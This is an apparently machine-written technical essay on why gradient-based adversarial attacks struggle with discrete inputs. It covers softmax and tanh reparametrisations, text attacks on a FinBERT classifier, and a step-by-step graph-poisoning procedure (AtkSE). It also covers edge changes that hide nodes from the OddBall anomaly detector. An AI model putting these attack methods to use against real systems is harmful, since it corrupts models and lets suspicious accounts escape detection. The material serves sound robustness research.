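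Adam helps more because it divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which cancels any constant factor. If the gradient is steady, each step in w is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the pixel's value. This removes one of the two slopes, so a pixel at level 1 moves 64 times more slowly than one at mid-grey, rather than 4,100 times. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves a mid-grey pixel by about 1.3 levels and a pixel at level 1 by about 0.02.

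For pixels closer to black, the number of steps matters. An attack that starts a black pixel at w = −7.25 has to raise w to about −3.1 before the pixel rounds to level 1. In 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can't move such a pixel by a thousandth of a level. Adam also adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by, so it stops compensating for small gradients once they are much smaller than this constant.

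A long search largely overcomes the problem. With 10,000 steps for each value of c, Carlini and Wagner's tanh attack did about as well as projection on MNIST, even though most MNIST pixels start out black.

### Why softmax gradients vanish at a corner

Softmax has the same problem with many options at once. Raising one score increases that option's probability and lowers all the others, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. Differentiating the softmax formula gives pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for the effect of a score on its own probability, and −pᵢpⱼ for its effect on another. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian:

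∂p/∂θ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. For three equally likely options, the Jacobian's diagonal entries are 0.22 and its other entries are −0.11. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its largest entry is only 0.0196. At a corner, where one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, the two matrices are identical, so the Jacobian is zero.

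To get the gradient for a score, let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to pⱼ, and let ḡ be the average of these derivatives, weighted by the probabilities. Then:

∂L/∂θⱼ = pⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ)

A word with a probability of one in a million therefore has a tiny gradient however much it would help the attack.

Text attacks usually start near a corner of the probability simplex because they start from a real sentence. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) studied how far a small change in wording could move a sentence's internal representation in FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, while the meaning stayed similar according to a second model. They gave each original token a score of 20 and the other 30,521 tokens in the vocabulary a score of 0. This put 0.99994 of the probability on the original token and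 made the softmax Jacobian nearly zero.

The small Jacobian caused a problem in an experiment that compared the predicted and actual movement of the classifier's score. The prediction treats the model as linear and stopped being useful at changes far smaller than any real paraphrase. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari lowered the original token's score from 20 to 10 for this experiment, which makes each alternative about 9,200 times as likely. They kept it at 20 in their other experiments with blended tokens, where they measured ratios that don't depend on the overall scale of the gradient.

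With a score of 10, however, the original token has a probability of only 0.42. The other 0.58 is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so every word in the sentence becomes a blend of the original and roughly the average of all words. The gradient is larger, but it describes the model's response to an input much further from any real sentence.

### How slow the search can become

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, measured the delay in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn the highest reward. Their simplest case resembles the choice of a single word. Each option has a fixed payoff, and gradient ascent on the softmax scores tries to raise the average payoff. They used payoffs of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, exact gradients and two similar starting points. The formula above gives the first gradients:

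| Starting probabilities | Gradient for the best option | Gradient for the second-best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.042 | 0.007 | close to optimal after 100 steps |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.038 | over 7,000 steps to leave the wrong corner |

In the second run, the second-best option's score rises about four times as fast as the best option's because its probability is five times as high. The search moves towards the second-best option's corner, where the gradient for the best option's score is tiny because that option has a small probability and is only 0.1 better.

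Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, prove that softmax gradient ascent on an expected payoff is inevitably sensitive to its starting point. With a learning rate of at most 1, some starting points keep the search near a wrong corner for a time inversely proportional to the best option's initial probability. They also tried larger learning rates and normalised gradients, but neither worked well even in small problems.

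By this rule, the starting scores in Guo and colleagues' text attack should matter a great deal. Raising the original token's score from 12 to 15 makes each alternative about 16 times less likely, so plain gradient ascent could take 16 times as long to move away from the original token. Their attack still succeeds within 100 steps, presumably because it uses Adam, which rescales the gradient for each score separately. Unlike normalising the whole gradient, this loses the relative sizes of the gradients. If one word has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and another has 10⁻⁷, Adam raises both scores at about the same rate.

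Softmax gradient ascent can do worse when decisions are linked. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems with many states in which it takes exponentially many steps to get even moderately close to the best result. A sentence also contains many choices, but in the paper's problems each action affects which choices come next, so the result doesn't carry over directly to text attacks.

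One remedy is to reward spread-out probabilities with an entropy bonus. In their paper on convergence rates, Mei and colleagues prove that the bonus makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of steps t, whereas without it the error shrinks at best in proportion to 1/t. But the bonus also changes the best solution, which for the payoffs above and an entropy weight of 0.1 gives the best option a probability of 0.73 and the second-best 0.27. Mei and colleagues therefore suggest using the bonus first and then switching it off.

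An attacker who wants a one-hot solution usually adds the opposite penalty, which discourages spread-out probabilities. If the attacker applies that penalty too early, it pushes the search into the region where softmax gradients are smallest. This is another reason to start with a weak penalty and strengthen it later.

### False stationary points

Any smooth change of variables that reaches the edge of the allowed set inevitably causes some flattening. In *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022) study stationary points, where no small allowed change improves the objective to first order. A change of variables creates a false stationary point if the gradient is zero for the new variable but an allowed change in the original variable could still improve the objective.

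Changing variables can create false stationary points. A point is safe from this, whatever the objective, exactly when small changes in the new variable can produce every allowed direction of movement in the original one. At any other point, some linear objective creates a false stationary point.

This condition fails at the edge of a pixel's range. A black pixel, for example, can get lighter but not darker. If its value were a smooth function of w with a non-zero slope at black, moving w one way would lighten the pixel, and moving it the other way would push its value below zero. The slope at black must therefore be zero, even if a lighter pixel would improve the attack.

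Curvature can reveal some false stationary points. Levin and colleagues analyse a substitution in which each probability is the square of a coordinate, pᵢ = yᵢ², and the vector y has length 1. False stationary points can occur only where some coordinate is zero. If a word's coordinate is zero and raising its probability would lower the loss, the loss is at a local peak in that coordinate, so a small nudge in either direction lowers it. Levin and colleagues prove that any point that passes both the gradient and curvature tests is a stationary point of the original problem.

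The theorem applies to substitutions that cover the whole set. Tanh and softmax reach its edges only at infinite values of w or θ. At finite values they allow movement in every direction, so they create no exact false stationary points. But their gradients shrink towards the edges, so a search that stops when the gradient is small can still stop in the wrong place.

As a token's probability falls, its gradient shrinks more slowly with squaring than with softmax. At a probability of one in a million, the gradient is about 0.002 with squaring and 0.000001 with softmax. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* proposes the escort transform, which has the same advantage. It replaces the exponentials in softmax with powers of the absolute scores, and with a power of 2 its gradient scales with the square root of the probability. In a test with three options, it avoided the long plateau that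 softmax produced. But its convergence guarantee weakens as the number of options grows, which matters for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Half a word and part of an edge

Even with a perfect change of variables, the gradient depends on how the model responds to inputs that lie between valid discrete ones. A language model can process a weighted average of word embeddings, but its ordinary training data contains only whole words. A graph network can process an edge of strength 0.3, but the graphs it is trained on usually contain only whole edges.

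Correct behaviour on real inputs puts no limit on the gradient between them. Let t run from 0 for the original word to 1 for a replacement, and suppose the full replacement raises the attacker's score by 1. Two models could then respond as follows:

f(t) = t and f(t) = t − 3t(1 − t)

Suppose an input moves in a straight line from the original token's embedding at t = 0 to a replacement's embedding at t = 1, and consider two possible loss functions along that line, t and t − 3t(1 − t). They agree at both endpoints, so no test on real text could tell them apart. At t = 0 the first has a slope of 1, but the second has a slope of −2, which would lead an attacker trying to increase the loss to reject a useful replacement. Replacing the 3 with another number can give any slope at t = 0. Real networks are usually smoother than this, but nothing in the training data guarantees it.

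HotFlip never gives the classifier a blend of texts, but it doesn't entirely avoid this problem because it ranks replacements by the gradient at the current text.

On graphs, the error can come from ordinary averaging. Suppose a node's value is the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by the strength of each edge. If the node has n neighbours with value 0, adding an edge of strength t to a node with value v gives:

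average = vt/(n + t)

The slope at t = 0 is v/n, but the full edge raises the average by only v/(n + 1). The slope therefore exaggerates the effect most for nodes with few neighbours, which can put the wrong edge first:

| New edge | Slope at t = 0 | Average of five slopes | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, v = 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| n = 10, v = 6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The slope at 0 ranks the first edge higher, but the second has the larger effect. Averaging the slopes at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives the right order.

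### Averaging gradients along an edge flip

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, build an attack on this kind of average, known as an integrated gradient. The attacker knows the training labels but not the target model, and corrupts the graph before that model trains on it. The attack, AtkSE, trains a substitute model and flips one edge at a time:

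1. Train the substitute model on the current graph.
2. Compute the gradient for every pair of nodes, and discard pairs whose gradient has the wrong sign for a flip.
3. Keep the 64 pairs with the largest gradients.
4. Average each pair's gradient over edge strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, processing 16 pairs at once.
5. Flip the edge with the largest average, and repeat until the budget runs out.

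Averaging the gradient over every strength between 0 and 1 would give the exact change in the substitute model's loss from flipping that edge alone. Testing 64 flips directly would give the same information in 64 runs of the model. The batches need only 20 gradient computations, but flips in the same batch can interfere with one another if they share a node.

Liu and colleagues plotted the gradient across the whole flip for four example edges. It varied smoothly, but its value at the current edge state was too high for three of them and too low for the fourth.

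They also found errors unrelated to partial edges. When they retrained the substitute model 500 times from different random starts, the gradient averaged 0.007 for one edge and 0.004 for another. Flipping the first edge was more damaging, but the two edges' gradient values overlapped across runs, so a single run could rank them in the wrong order. Very small random changes to the nodes' features also made the gradient noisy. AtkSE reduces these errors by averaging gradients over five slightly altered copies of the features and carrying forward 80 per cent of the gradient from the previous flip.

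Liu and colleagues tested AtkSE on four data sets and two kinds of network, with a budget of 5 per cent of the edges. Meta-Self, the best earlier method, uses the gradient at the current edge state. AtkSE beat it in seven of the eight tests and lowered accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points more on average. These are the accuracies of the graph convolutional network they attacked, in per cent:

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
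|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Random flips | 81.2 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |
| Meta-Self | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |

Meta-Self improves on random flips by much more than AtkSE improves on Meta-Self, so the gradient at the current edge state is a useful guide despite its errors.

Only part of AtkSE's advantage comes from the integrated gradient. When Liu and colleagues removed both the shortlist and the averaging along the flip, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, with changes ranging from a 0.2-point drop to a 2.0-point rise. Removing both is a reasonable test of the averaging, because a shortlist ranked by the original gradient can't change which edge comes first. Removing the carry-over from earlier flips raised accuracy by a similar amount, 0.9 points. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance on some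 of the data sets, where the spread between runs was about one point.

The integrated gradient also takes a lot of computation if the attack calculates it for every possible flip. Liu and colleagues object to an earlier method for this reason. A more accurate estimate for each flip doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, because the flips can interact.

### Discrete edges with continuous variables behind them

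An attacker can avoid partial edges by running the model only on whole edges, while using continuous variables to store progress. *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021) does this against OddBall, a system that looks for suspicious accounts in a network. OddBall counts each node's neighbours and the edges among them, fits a line to the logarithms of these counts, and flags nodes far from the line. Such nodes often belong to a group where nearly every pair is connected, or sit at the centre of a star whose other members have few edges between them.

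BinarizedAttack tries to make certain nodes look normal with a limited number of edge changes. It gives each pair of nodes a continuous variable and a discrete one, which determines whether the attack adds or removes an edge between them. It computes the anomaly scores with the discrete variables, uses gradients to update the continuous ones, and then updates the discrete variables to match.

Whole edges matter when counting the edges among a node's neighbours, because the count multiplies edge strengths. A triangle of three half-strength edges counts as only an eighth of a triangle, so the score of a relaxed graph can be far from the score of any graph the attacker could build.

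The continuous variables also prevent rounding from erasing small steps. Suppose a variable starts at 0.3, an edge flips when it reaches 0.5, and each gradient step adds 0.05. Rounding the variable itself after every step would return it to 0 each time. Keeping the unrounded value lets the steps accumulate, so the edge flips after four steps. Zhu and colleagues report that BinarizedAttack outperforms other gradient-based methods on this problem.

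### The bias of straight-through gradients

BinarizedAttack borrows its approach from the training of binarised neural networks. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a common substitute is the straight-through gradient, which treats that derivative as 1.

The straight-through gradient is usually biased, meaning its average differs from the true gradient of the expected loss. Take the loss (z − 0.4)², where z must be 0 or 1, and let p be the probability that z is 1. The loss is 0.16 at z = 0 and 0.36 at z = 1, so the expected loss is 0.16 + 0.2p. Its gradient with respect to p is always 0.2, so the best choice is p = 0.

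The straight-through method uses the slope of the loss at the sampled value, which is −0.8 at 0 and 1.2 at 1. On average this gives:

1.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = 2p − 0.8

The gradient of the relaxed loss has the wrong sign whenever p is below 0.4. Descent therefore settles at p = 0.4, even though z = 1 is always worse than z = 0. The method would be exact for a linear loss, because its slope equals the difference between the losses at z = 1 and z = 0.

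Rounding without random draws fails differently, because z can switch between 0 and 1 indefinitely. If a continuous variable below 0.5 gives z = 0, the slope of −0.8 pushes the variable up until z becomes 1. The slope of 1.2 then pushes it back down until z returns to 0. The attacker can record the best discrete solution found along the way, but the final one may be no better than a random choice between the two values.

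The attacker can also get an unbiased estimate of the gradient by multiplying the loss of each draw by 1/p if z is 1 and by −1/(1 − p) if z is 0. At p = 0.5 the two possible results are 0.72 and −0.32, which average to the correct gradient of 0.2. But single draws are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.52, more than twice the gradient.

### Temperature, bias and noise

Gumbel-softmax lets the attacker trade bias against noise by changing the temperature. For a choice between 0 and 1, the relaxed draw is x = sigmoid((θ + g)/T), where θ is the score for 1 relative to 0 and g is the difference between two draws of Gumbel noise. Its derivative is:

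dx/dθ = x(1 − x)/T

At a low temperature, most draws land so close to 0 or 1 that this derivative is almost zero. For the few that land near the middle, it is much larger, up to 2.5 at T = 0.1 and 25 at T = 0.01. As the temperature falls, the average gradient becomes more accurate but depends increasingly on these rare draws.

The same loss shows the size of the effect. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the true gradient of the expected loss with respect to θ is 0.05. The last column gives the number of draws needed to bring the standard error down to half of that:

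| Temperature | Average gradient | Standard deviation of one draw | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.07 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.31 | 155 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 1,600 |

In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 removes nearly all the bias. Lowering it further to 0.01 barely reduces the bias and needs ten times as many draws, because the variance grows in proportion to 1/T at low temperatures.

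Bias can also change which solution the optimiser finds. At T = 1, the average relaxed loss is 0.093 when the two options are equally likely, below the 0.16 of the best discrete choice, z = 0, so the optimiser selects a mixture instead. At T = 0.1, the same mixture has an average relaxed loss of 0.235, and the optimiser correctly selects z = 0.

A combined method gives the model a sampled real word but computes the gradient using the Gumbel-softmax derivative. The model then never receives a blend of words, but the gradient has the bias of the straight-through estimator because it uses the slope at a real word in place of the difference between two words.

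Averaging gradients over steps reduces the noise without requiring more draws per step. Guo and colleagues use ten draws per step, and Adam's running average, with its usual settings, reduces noise about as much as a plain average over 19 steps. The combined effect is equivalent to about 190 draws, which is enough for the example at T = 0.1 but far too few at T = 0.01.
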